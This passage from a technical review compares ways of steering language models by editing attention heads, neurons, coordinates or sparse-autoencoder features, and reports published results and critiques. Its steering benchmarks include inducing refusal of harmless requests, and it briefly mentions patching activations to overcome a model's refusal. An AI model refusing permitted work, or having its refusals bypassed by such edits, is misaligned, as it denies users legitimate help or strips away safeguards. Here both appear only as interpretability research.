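The method starts from pairs of prompts that differ in one word. The original prompt $p_o$ might ask for a reply in prose to the question "What is time?", and the contrasting prompt $p_c$ for one in verse. The model answers both, which gives a prose response $r_o$ and a verse response $r_c$. GCM then runs the model on the original prompt, patches in the output $z_c$ that one head had on the contrasting prompt, and computes the indirect effect

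$$\text{IE}(z) = \log \pi(r_c \mid p_o,\, z \leftarrow z_c) - \log \pi(r_o \mid p_o,\, z \leftarrow z_c),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to a response. A high score means that with this one head patched, the model favours the verse response, even though the prompt asks for prose. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so an influence spread thinly over a hundred tokens still counts, and nobody has to judge any text at this stage. The formula does not subtract the value without the patch. That value is the same for every head, so leaving it out does not change the ranking.

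Exact scores require separate runs for every head. A cheaper version, attribution patching, estimates the change that the patch causes from a gradient:

$$\Delta\text{IE}(z) \approx \nabla_z \log\frac{\pi(r_c)}{\pi(r_o)} \cdot (z_c - z_o).$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all heads at once. (Sankaranarayanan and colleagues print the difference as $z_o - z_c$, which would reverse the ranking and is presumably a mistake.) Another version, the knockout, sets the head's output to zero and needs no contrasting prompt.

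The evaluation of GCM covered three tasks, with 50 pairs of prompts for each. Refusal induction means making a model refuse harmless requests, using pairs such as a request for instructions on planting a flower and one for instructions on planting a bomb. In sycophancy reduction, the user says they love or hate a haiku and asks for a critique, and steering should make the model criticize the haiku even when the user loves it. The third task is switching the model's output from prose to verse. The models were Qwen1.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and SOLAR-10.7B.

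The study compared GCM's rankings with random selection and with a ranking by probes, as in Inference-Time Intervention. It then steered the top $k$ percent of heads by adding a difference in means, by overwriting each head's output with a multiple of its average on the contrasting prompts (mean steering), or by training a low-rank edit (ReFT). Llama 3.1 70B judged the replies, and a reply counted as a success only if it got top marks for the target behaviour, relevance and fluency.

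The table shows four cases where activation patching, the exact version of GCM, beat probes and four where it lost. Each number is the success rate averaged over 120 settings, which combine ten strengths with twelve values of $k$ from 1 to 100 percent.

| Model | Task | Edit | Activation patching | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | Refusal | Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| OLMo-13B | Sycophancy | Mean steering | 0.67 | 0.48 |
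| OLMo-13B | Verse | Difference in means | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | Verse | Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| OLMo-13B | Refusal | Difference in means | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Qwen-14B | Verse | Mean steering | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | Sycophancy | Mean steering | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | Verse | Mean steering | 0.13 | 0.33 |

Across all 27 combinations of model, task and edit, activation patching beat probes in 18, tied in 3 and lost in 6. Both patching methods averaged 0.40, probes 0.34, random heads 0.27 and knockouts 0.26. Probes can do worse than choosing heads at random, as they did for refusal in Qwen with difference in means, where probes scored 0.20 and random heads 0.25.

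Whether activation patching selects better heads than probes depends on the edit. Activation patching was significantly better in eight of the nine combinations of model and task with difference in means, in five with mean steering, and in three with ReFT. ReFT trains its edit for the heads it is given, which may make up for a poor choice. For verse in OLMo, it did better on random heads (0.43) than on those that activation patching selected (0.33). The significance tests treat every setting as a separate observation, although neighbouring settings share prompts and most of their heads, so the evidence is weaker than the very small p-values suggest.

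A method with a low average success rate can still work well at some settings. For verse in Qwen with mean steering, probes had a clearly higher average than attribution patching, but attribution patching reached 98 percent success with 7 percent of the heads and a strength of 9. However, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found these best settings on the same 50 prompts they had used to rank the heads and build the vectors. On new datasets, success rates ranged from 10 to 30 percent for sycophancy, 40 to 80 percent for refusal and 20 to 80 percent for verse.

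### How many heads an edit needs

On the original prompts, steering at most 5 percent of heads could reach an 80 percent success rate for every task and model except refusal in SOLAR. Careful selection was not always necessary, since steering a random 3 percent of heads was enough for complete success on sycophancy. For some models and tasks, steering every head at a strength of 1 also worked about as well as steering selected heads, though it sometimes made replies less fluent or relevant.

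Steering all heads this gently did little harm to scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Scores tended to drop most with the rankings that found the smallest sets of relevant heads. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues expect selecting heads to matter more for harder goals, such as steering several concepts at once, but did not test this.

Other work needed far more than a few heads. *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (2025) ranked heads by probe accuracy in two reasoning models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. On competition mathematics, steering about 38 percent of heads gave the best balance of accuracy and length.

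The choice of heads matters even when many are selected. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) selected heads by their direct contribution to the output. Steering a random half of all heads instead worked substantially worse and made the model's output collapse about 17 times as often. Steering only the heads the method had left out was even worse. *LocUS* (2026) intervenes on units finer than whole heads, changing only a subspace of each selected head's output that aligns with the concept.

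### When other heads compensate

Ranking heads by their individual effects can misjudge their importance, because other heads may take over when a researcher removes one. The best-studied case is the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Three heads, called name movers, help write this name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the logit margin between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads make up most of the loss, as their combined contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68.

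Tests on the intact model mostly miss these backups. Gong and colleagues measured how often a score ranks a backup above some other head, where chance is 50 percent. Removing heads one at a time gave 60 percent, and the best gradient-based score gave 67 percent. Ranking heads by how much their effects grew after the name movers were removed gave 94 percent.

Compensation also occurs in larger models and on ordinary text. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that several model families also compensate for the removal of single heads, but the amount varies greatly from token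 to token.

Models also differ in how often changing an answer requires removing more than one head. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) removed groups of heads from models that answer questions about images. In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5 percent of the answers that changed when a group was removed stayed the same when only one head was removed, compared with 35.3 percent in PaliGemma 3B.

Backup heads explain only part of the compensation. Removing a head tends to shrink the residual stream, and the normalisation step then scales up what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure rough. Other heads normally suppress the answer and do so less once the name movers are removed. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 percent of the compensation in the "Mary" example to two such heads.

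Rushing and Nanda argue that rankings remain useful despite this. A few heads matter so much more than the rest that even a large underestimate rarely changes which ones rank highest, although it can misplace borderline heads. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) supports the premise for two image tasks, where a handful of heads accounted for nearly the whole effect.

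The objection is also weaker against methods that patch a head in rather than removing it. Suppose either of two heads can produce an answer alone. If both are active, removing one changes nothing, so that head appears to have no effect. If both are inactive, patching one in produces the answer, which shows that the head can produce it alone. When the answer requires both heads, removing either one prevents the answer, but patching in one at a time fails to detect either head.

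*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compares rankings from the two kinds of test. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ in a single word, and 0.51 for the "Mary" task with unrelated names in the second prompt. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation for that version of the "Mary" task was only 0.15. The paper proves that the disagreement is small when changing the prompt barely changes the activations of the head or the rest of the model. GCM's prompts also differ in just one word, which should reduce the disagreement, but that word leads to an entirely different response, so the activations may still differ greatly.

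GCM's results fit this account, since patching heads in worked much better than knocking them out. Compensation may not be the only reason, because the knockouts used zeros rather than the averages that Mueller and colleagues prefer. For steering, one head that can produce a behaviour may be enough to add it, but suppressing the behaviour by removing heads requires finding the backup heads too.

A model can also compensate for a missing head by reasoning in text. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) zeroed three heads in Gemma-4-26B, and the model's direct answers on a visual reasoning task fell to chance. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, accuracy returned to 100 percent. Tests on direct answers can therefore overstate how much control a few heads give over a model that reasons before it answers.

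## The case for individual neurons and coordinates

The argument for steering only some heads also applies to the coordinates within a head. If some of a head's 128 coordinates help with a task and others hurt, editing only the helpful ones should work better than steering the whole head. The smallest unit to edit is a single coordinate, and researchers have tried this on MLP neurons, head outputs and MLP outputs. Of these, only MLP neurons have a nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately, which affects how to interpret a successful edit.

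### AUSteer

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, start from the way a weight matrix $W$ acts on an activation $x$:

$$y = Wx = \sum_i x_i\, W_{:,i} .$$

Multiplying a matrix by a vector $x$ gives a sum of the matrix's columns, each multiplied by one coordinate of $x$. Changing $x_i$ changes only how much of column $i$ enters the sum. Feng and colleagues call each column an atomic unit, which is why their method is named AUSteer. For a head's output, each column is a fixed direction in the residual stream.

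They first tested one head in Llama 2 7B Chat on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. The unedited model answered 70.52 percent correctly. Steering the whole head raised this to 71.56 percent with Inference-Time Intervention and to 73.70 percent with SADI, a method that scales activations instead of adding a fixed vector. They then steered every fourth coordinate of the head individually. Some coordinates raised accuracy and some lowered it, and steering coordinate 84 alone raised it to 74.53 percent. Steering four helpful coordinates together raised accuracy further, but adding two harmful ones reduced the gain.

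Coordinate 84's lead over SADI is 27 of 3,270 questions. The coordinate was also the best of 32, so part of the lead may be luck. On a sample question whose answer was "yes", steering it made "yes" more likely and "no" less likely. A coordinate that simply made "yes" more likely, whatever the question, would also improve the accuracy of a model that answers "no" too often. The variation within the head is more convincing, and Feng and colleagues also found it in other heads and in MLP outputs.

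Testing every coordinate this way would take too long, since the MLP outputs of Llama 2 7B alone have 131,072. AUSteer ranks them by counting signs. It takes up to 1,000 pairs of texts, for instance a question with a right answer and the same question with a wrong one, and computes the share of pairs in which coordinate $i$ is higher for the right answer:

$$r_i^{+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\!\left(x_i^{j,\text{right}} > x_i^{j,\text{wrong}}\right).$$

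The share $r_i^{-}$ is the fraction of pairs in which the coordinate is lower, and the coordinate's score is the larger of this share and the share in which it is higher. A coordinate that is higher in 900 of 1,000 pairs scores 0.9, whether the typical difference is 0.01 or 10. Activations grow with depth, so a ranking by the size of the difference would favour late layers.

AUSteer then scales the $k$ coordinates with the highest scores:

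$$x_i' = (1+\gamma_i)\,x_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \begin{cases} \alpha\, r_i^{+} & \text{if } r_i^{+} > r_i^{-},\\ -\alpha\, r_i^{-} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

These edits are few but large. With a score of 0.9 and $\alpha = 50$, a typical strength in the study, the first case multiplies the coordinate by 46. Feng and colleagues write that scaling preserves the coordinate's sign, but this is true only when $\gamma_i > -1$. Their best strengths were all at least 8, so the second case reverses the coordinate's sign and at least triples its magnitude.

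The rule also moves a coordinate in the intended direction only if its current value is positive. Suppose a coordinate is typically $-1$ for right answers and $-2$ for wrong ones. According to its score, it should be raised, but multiplying it by 46 makes it far more negative. The method may still work because most of the selected coordinates are positive, or because the strength search finds values that happen to help.

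The main comparison covers three commonsense reasoning tests and two tests of arithmetic word problems. The table gives average accuracy in percent. CAA stands for contrastive activation addition.

| Method | Coordinates edited | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | 56.01 | 78.21 | 78.64 |
| CAA | 3,584 or 4,096 | 58.47 | 81.11 | 80.63 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 2 to 64 whole heads | 58.97 | 81.17 | 80.16 |
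| SADI | 2 to 64 whole heads | 59.49 | 82.05 | 80.80 |
| AUSteer on heads | At most 100 | 59.64 | 82.83 | 83.21 |
| AUSteer on MLP outputs | At most 100 | 61.34 | 83.96 | 81.50 |

AUSteer had the highest average in every model, though part of its lead in Llama and Gemma comes from editing MLP outputs. When AUSteer and SADI both edit heads, AUSteer leads by 0.15 points in Llama, 0.78 in Gemma and 2.41 in Qwen. The best number of coordinates ranged from 2 to 100 across tasks and models. Tuning $k$ and $\alpha$ on only 100 examples still gave 61.03 percent in Llama, so the result does not depend on an exhaustive search.

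On open-ended prompts, GPT-5-mini picked AUSteer's replies more often than SADI's, but human ratings of the two differed by at most 0.2 points on a five-point scale. In a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B, AUSteer raised scores on three commonsense tests by 0.6 to 1.8 points. Feng and colleagues did not run the coarser methods on that model.

### Fewer coordinates or a better edit?

AUSteer differs from the older methods in which coordinates it edits and how it edits them. An ablation in Gemma 2 9B helps to separate the two by replacing AUSteer's scaling with a fixed shift. This lowered the average from 83.96 to 82.05 percent, the same as SADI's, so AUSteer's lead over SADI depends on the scaling.

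However, SADI also adapts its edit to the input, so the fixed version of AUSteer is better compared with methods that add fixed vectors. Inference-Time Intervention reached 81.17 percent and CAA reached 81.11 percent, both about a point lower than fixed AUSteer. The ablation shows that 100 coordinates can match thousands, but it doesn't show that using fewer coordinates caused the difference, because the methods also edit different components.

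Using a ranking to choose coordinates mattered much more than which ranking was used. Editing random coordinates gave 79.08 percent, less than a point above no edit. Ranking by the size of the activation difference gave 83.12 percent, and ranking by counting signs gave only 0.84 points more.

Feng and colleagues also argue that editing more coordinates does harm. On COPA, one of the commonsense tests, Llama 2 7B scored 82.8 percent with fewer than 100 coordinates edited, 77.2 with 200 and 70.8 with 1,000, which was also its score with no edit. But CAA shifts all 4,096 coordinates of the stream and scored 75.2 percent on this test, so the decline is evidence against scaling many coordinates by this rule, not against dense edits in general. Editing fewer coordinates also doesn't save noticeable time, since AUSteer took 0.46 seconds per example in Gemma and SADI took 0.47.

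### Distributed Sparse Interventions

A coordinate's value can differ reliably between right and wrong answers without later layers using it. Coordinates can also interact, so the ones that work best alone may not form the best set. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt et al., 2026) addresses both problems with an optimiser. Its four-step method, DSI, edits the outputs of attention heads at the last token of the prompt. It can choose from all heads in all layers, which gives between 69,632 and 147,456 candidate coordinates in the three models tested.

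1. Average each coordinate over prompts with ten worked examples and over prompts with none. Call the difference $a'$.
2. On the prompts without examples, compute the gradient $g$ of the correct token's logit with respect to each coordinate. Raw gradients are noisy in deep networks, so DSI uses a modified version that treats some nonlinear steps as multiplication by a constant.
3. Estimate each coordinate's effect as $g_i a'_i$ and select the $n$ coordinates with the largest estimates.
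4. Give each selected coordinate its own factor $s_i$, so that the edit adds $s_i a'_i$. Adjust the factors repeatedly to make the correct answers more likely, allowing coordinates to enter or leave the set as long as at most $n$ factors are nonzero.

The last step, recomputing the gradient after an edit, helps because it captures interactions between edits. Suppose a model computes $x \cdot x$. One edit adds $\delta_1$ to $x$ before the model copies it, and a second adds $\delta_2$ to one of the copies. The output becomes $(x+\delta_1)(x+\delta_1+\delta_2)$. If $x$, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are all 1, the first edit alone raises the output from 1 to 4, and the second alone raises it to 2. Together they raise it to 6, one more than if their separate effects simply added.

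Ernst and colleagues found such effects in Llama 3.2 3B as it translated English words into French. Even among the 16 coordinates with the highest estimates, some lowered the correct token's logit, and the best strength varied across coordinates.

Ernst and colleagues evaluated the edit on 12 of the tasks from the function-vector study. For each task, they fitted it on half of the examples and tested it on the other half. Six of the tasks are extractive, meaning the answer is in the prompt (picking the fruit from three words), and six are abstractive, meaning it is not (naming a country's capital). The table gives average accuracy on prompts that contain no examples, counting only the first token of each answer. The function vectors are applied at the best layer for each task.

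| Edit | Llama 3.2 3B, abstractive | Llama 3.2 3B, extractive | Qwen3 8B, abstractive | Qwen3 8B, extractive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Function vector | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 64 coordinates, raw gradient, one shared strength | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| 64 coordinates, modified gradient, one shared strength | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 64 coordinates, full DSI | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
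| 3,072 or 4,096 coordinates, modified gradient, one shared strength | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 3,072 or 4,096 coordinates, full DSI | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

Increasing the number of edited coordinates from 64 to the full width of the stream raised accuracy by 12 to 27 percentage points when all coordinates shared one strength, but by only one or two points with full DSI. Sparsity itself therefore did not improve the edit; optimisation did, enough to make 64 coordinates almost as good as thousands. The optimised edits were not consistently larger in total strength than the others, so greater strength does not explain their advantage.

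The gap between DSI and function vectors is weak evidence about granularity, because DSI fits its edit to each task, while function vectors sum the average outputs of one set of heads chosen for all tasks. Even the simplest sparse edit, which beat function vectors in three of the four columns, chooses coordinates for each task and tunes their strength. A dense vector optimised on the same prompts would be a fairer comparison.

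AxBench comes closer to such a test. In this benchmark, a language model judges whether steered replies express a given concept, follow the instruction, and read fluently. On 500 concepts each in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, DSI performed about as well as recent dense methods when it could edit as many coordinates as the stream has. It did as well with 1,024 coordinates but scored lower with 64, though Ernst and colleagues still describe that result as on par with dense baselines. This is further evidence that editing fewer coordinates can have a similar effect.

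Many of these coordinates are not specific to a concept. Ernst and colleagues examined 256-coordinate edits for 150 concepts that DSI steered well in the 9B model. Eighty-one coordinates each appeared in more than 80 percent of the edits, although the concepts ranged from grammar to food. Almost a third of a typical edit seems to support steering in general.

Spreading the edit over layers helps when it uses few coordinates. When DSI was restricted to one layer, a third of the way through the model, it did much worse than the multi-layer version on small sets of coordinates but matched it with 64 or more. In a model such as Llama, a one-layer edit adds a constant vector to the residual stream, as Inference-Time Intervention does at each layer. With 64 or more coordinates, DSI amounts to optimising a steering vector built from a limited set of components.

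### Sparse circuits of MLP neurons

The evidence for MLP neurons comes mainly from circuits, which are sets of units that suffice for a behaviour. In their study of subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues used sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", after which the model should prefer "have" to "has". To test a set $C$, they hold every other unit of the same kind at its average value. They then compute how much of the model's preference survives:

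$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

Here $m$ is the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one, $M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ means all units are held at their averages. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. The reverse test, completeness, holds the circuit's units at their averages and leaves the other units alone. The result should be 0.

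A circuit of about 200 MLP neurons, out of roughly 459,000 at each token position, came close to perfect on both measures. The number of distinct neurons is probably smaller, since a neuron counts once per position. Using the neurons themselves instead of the MLP's output made circuits 100 times smaller, as it also did in Gemma 2 2B. A better ranking method, RelP, reduced their size further. RelP modifies the gradient much as DSI does and needs one backward pass, where the older method used ten. With both changes, neuron circuits were as small as circuits of SAE features, which need a separately trained network.

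A sparse circuit doesn't necessarily give good steering. The test uses only four simple sentence templates and a choice between two verb forms. The attention heads also keep running during the test, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism. But fixing a small set of neurons at their average values removes nearly all of the model's preference between the verb forms, so the completeness result is a form of control.

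Arora and colleagues also changed a model's behaviour by scaling a single neuron. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct a set of 50 questions, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", and scaled one neuron in layer 23 by factors from 0 to 2. This could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

*Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a short exploratory project on Gemma 2 2B, provides similar evidence. It compared two prompts that lead to different capitals and ranked neurons by the change in activation times the gradient. Transferring the activation differences of the top 100 neurons shifted a logit by 11.06, compared with 0.05 for random neurons. In the instruction-tuned version of the model, the method shifted logits by 5 to 7 but did not overcome refusal. Overcoming it required patching the residual stream at all layers and prompt positions.

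### Steering a conversation with one neuron

Changing a model's next word is easier than changing its manner over a whole conversation. In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) tried to change manner using one MLP neuron in Qwen3.5-4B, with the goal of creating a chat character that is sometimes warm and sometimes guarded.

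They wrote a guarded and an eager reply to each of eight messages and ranked neurons by the average difference in activation, multiplied by the length of the vector that each neuron writes to the stream. This selected neuron 7515 in layer 9. To compare neurons fairly, they set the size of the edit by its effect on the stream:

$$\Delta s_j = d\,\frac{m_\ell}{\lVert v_j \rVert},$$

where $v_j$ is the neuron's output vector, $m_\ell$ the median length of the stream's activation after layer $\ell$, and $d$ the dose. A dose of 0.3 adds a vector 30 percent as long as a typical activation.

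Three language models rated how distant the replies were on a scale from 1 to 5. Without steering, the average ratings were 1.08 to 1.17. A dose of 0.3 raised them to between 2.58 and 2.96. Equally strong edits to three random neurons gave 1.17 to 2.00, so some of the effect comes from simply disturbing the model. Chawla and Dhiman then reversed the dose at set points in a dialogue. The raters judged that the replies moved in the intended direction in 18 to 21 of the 24 planned switches between warm and cool, compared with 7 to 9 for a random neuron.

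Finding a suitable neuron was the hard part. Four published recipes for steering with a single neuron all failed to give the intended style. The "Partner" neuron, for example, inserted the word "partner", and another produced repetitive nonsense.

This edit is also ordinary steering, except that the direction was chosen from the output vectors of the model's 294,912 neurons. Chawla and Dhiman showed that one of these vectors can shift a social style. They compared their neuron with other neurons, not with a difference-in-means direction from the same 16 replies, so they did not show that it works better than a direction computed for the purpose.

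### When the coordinates are arbitrary

AUSteer and DSI edit coordinates that have a weaker claim to be natural units than MLP neurons. A head computes its output with one matrix, $V$, and writes it to the stream with another, $Q$. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$(Q R^{-1})(R V) = Q V,$$

so replacing $V$ with $RV$ and $Q$ with $QR^{-1}$ changes every coordinate of the head's output and none of the model's answers. There is thus a copy of Llama 2 that behaves identically but in which coordinate 84 of the same head is a mixture of all 128 original coordinates. Steering coordinate 84 in the copy would have a different effect.

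The residual stream allows a similar change. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, explains that RMSNorm, the normalisation step in many recent models, gives the same result whether one rotates the stream before or after it, so normalisation does not prevent the rotation. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) notes that LayerNorm, an older normalisation step, is an exception because it subtracts the mean over coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain. RMSNorm often has such gains too, but one can absorb them into the matrices that follow before rotating the stream.

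The number of coordinates in an edit then loses much of its meaning. Any steering vector changes one coordinate in some rotated basis and thousands in most others, but its length and its effect on the model are the same in all of them. "At most 100 coordinates" refers to the number changed in the basis in which the developers happened to store the weights.

Training does make the stored axes special to some extent, which weakens the objection. Elhage and colleagues measured this with kurtosis, a statistic that is higher when a few values are much larger than the rest. Features in random directions would give a kurtosis of about 3. The trained stream had a far higher kurtosis, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. The Adam optimiser is the likely cause of the high value.

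But coordinate axes can affect the result of training without lining up with useful concepts. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) studied Adam on a small matrix-recovery problem. Rotating the coordinates changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size, while reordering them or flipping their signs changed nothing. Over twelve instances, however, the rotated runs recovered the matrix about as well as the original ones.

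*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, that differed only in their random seed. Their residual streams looked like randomly rotated versions of one another. This suggests that training does not tie each concept to an axis in a model of this size, since the copies should then differ mainly in the order and signs of their coordinates. It also suggests that a coordinate's index has no meaning outside the training run that produced it.

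A direct test would rotate each head's output at random, undo the rotation in the next matrix, and repeat the whole search for coordinates. If the new coordinates steered just as well, the original ones would be just a convenient set of directions. Neither Feng and colleagues nor Ernst and colleagues report such a test. AUSteer's comparison with random coordinates shows that some coordinates work better than others, which would also be true after a rotation. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) does include a rotation control, and sparse edits stop working under it. However, the control rotates only the steering direction, not the model, so the edit points in an unrelated direction.

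Even if DSI's coordinates are arbitrary, its success shows that a few well-chosen directions, with well-chosen strengths, can control a task. DSI picks 64 directions from a pool of up to 147,456, and a pool of random directions might work equally well. Random directions are less likely to work as well as MLP neurons, because rotating the neurons would change what the nonlinearity does. DSI could also search MLP neurons, which would show whether a privileged basis allows edits with even fewer coordinates.

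## The case for sparse-autoencoder features

A researcher who searches over neurons or coordinates can choose only among the directions that the model's weights provide. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns candidate directions from the activations. Proponents hope that each direction, called an SAE feature, corresponds to a single concept, so that a researcher can look up the concept and turn it up or down.

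### Training the dictionary

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, one per feature, none of them negative. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the features' directions $d_i$, each of length 1:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_i z_i d_i .$$

Training adjusts both parts to minimise

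$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i .$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises feature activity, so the SAE learns to reconstruct each activation from few features. Some variants enforce this sparsity directly. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest feature values and sets the rest to zero, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and sets values below it to zero.

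In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on GPT-2 activations from a billion tokens, with 64 of 16,384 features active at a time. Some features stop activating during training, so an extra loss term trains them to reconstruct whatever the active features miss. In the 2024 work behind Golden Gate Claude, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet.

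### Editing one feature

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write out the usual edit, which sets feature $f$ to a chosen value $\alpha$:

1. Encode the activation $h$ to get $z$, decode it to get $\hat h$, and store the reconstruction error $e = h - \hat h$.
2. Replace $z_f$ with $\alpha$ and leave the other entries of $z$ unchanged.
3. Decode the edited list, add $e$ back, and let the model continue from the result.

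Everything except the edited feature cancels, which leaves

$$h' = h + (\alpha - z_f)\, d_f .$$

Editing one feature therefore adds one direction to the residual stream, by an amount that depends on how active the feature already was. If $\alpha = 8$, the edit adds $8d_f$ where the feature is inactive and $3d_f$ where its value is already 5. The edit changes one entry of $z$ but usually every coordinate of the stream. In a stream with 4,096 coordinates, adding $8d_f$ moves each coordinate by 0.125 if the direction is spread evenly across them.

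The other features don't stay fixed either. Encoding $h'$ again would give a different reading for any active feature whose encoder weights overlap with $d_f$, and later layers read the stream along directions that the SAE doesn't determine. An SAE is therefore another way to find a steering vector, and the case for using it depends on whether it finds better ones than other methods do.

### What a dictionary offers

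The main argument is that, under superposition, a single neuron often helps represent several concepts. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026), who developed a method for making Hindi or Spanish a model's default language, warn that a neuron that correlates with Hindi may also serve unrelated computations. They instead search a learned dictionary for features that are more active on Hindi text than on English text with the same meaning, and that make Hindi tokens more likely when amplified.

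A language model can also label features by reading the passages that activate each one most, and the website Neuronpedia publishes such labels for several open models. Someone who wants to steer towards a concept can search for it there instead of collecting contrasting examples. The labels can describe general concepts, since Templeton and colleagues found features that respond to the same thing in several languages and in images, although they had trained the SAE only on text.

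Training an SAE requires no labelled data, so it can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. But training takes a lot of computation, and *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that each model and each layer needs its own SAE. The approach takes little computation only for models whose SAEs someone has already published.

### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether features are better units than neurons for explaining a behaviour. They treated each feature's activity, and each SAE's reconstruction error, as a part of the model they could patch. They estimated the effect of every patch from gradients and kept the parts with the largest effects.

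For subject–verb agreement, about 100 sparse-autoencoder (SAE) features and reconstruction errors accounted for most of the behaviour of Pythia-70M, and about 500 for most of that of Gemma 2 2B. Accounting for half of the behaviour took around 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. The comparison favours features somewhat, because each reconstruction error counts as one part although it is a whole vector. Marks and colleagues also count any activation coordinate as a neuron. Arora and colleagues found equally small circuits using MLP neurons, so small size is no longer a strong argument for SAEs. Readability is still a strong argument, because human raters found Pythia's features significantly easier to interpret than its neurons.

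### SHIFT: removing gender from a classifier

Marks and colleagues used this readability in an experiment on short biographies. They trained a linear classifier on a model's activations to tell professors from nurses, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. The labels therefore don't show whether the classifier should use profession or gender. A difference in means computed from these examples would have the same problem, since it would mix the two.

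Their method, SHIFT, has four steps.

1. Find the features that contribute most to the classifier's accuracy on the training data.
2. Have a person inspect each one and decide whether it is relevant to the profession.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data, using activations from the edited model.

The person judged 55 of 67 features irrelevant in Pythia-70M and 43 of 46 in Gemma 2 2B. The table shows percent accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender columns show how often the classifier's answer matches the professor's or nurse's gender, so 50 means its answers don't depend on gender.

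| Classifier | Pythia, profession | Pythia, gender | Gemma, profession | Gemma, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 61.9 | 87.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 67.3 | 82.3 |
| Neurons removed, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 65.1 | 84.3 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 95.0 | 50.6 |

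SHIFT removed nearly all the reliance on gender. In Gemma it also damaged the useful signal, but retraining restored that signal without bringing the bias back. The result matched a classifier trained on balanced data, which SHIFT never used. The neuron edit did worse despite having access to balanced labels, because the neurons most involved in predicting gender also helped predict profession.

This is good evidence that features can separate two concepts that the available labels can't. However, the experiment covers one task in two small models, and it doesn't compare SHIFT with removing a gender direction computed from other text, which is often easy to collect. SHIFT is most useful when nobody knows in advance what the unwanted signal is.

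### Features that detect and features that produce

A label based on the text that activates a feature may not describe the effect of turning the feature up. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which detect a pattern in the text, from output features, which make certain tokens more likely. They apply the model's readout to each feature's direction $d_f$ and take the 20 highest-scoring tokens. The feature's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that appear in this list.

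The output score requires an edit. Arad and colleagues give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplify the feature. They find the token from the list that now ranks highest among all possible next tokens, and compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p ,$$

where $p$ is its probability, $r$ its rank and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in $P$ over the unedited model. The first factor is close to 1 for any likely token, so a score of 0.8 means roughly that the edit has made one of the feature's tokens 80 percent likely to come next.

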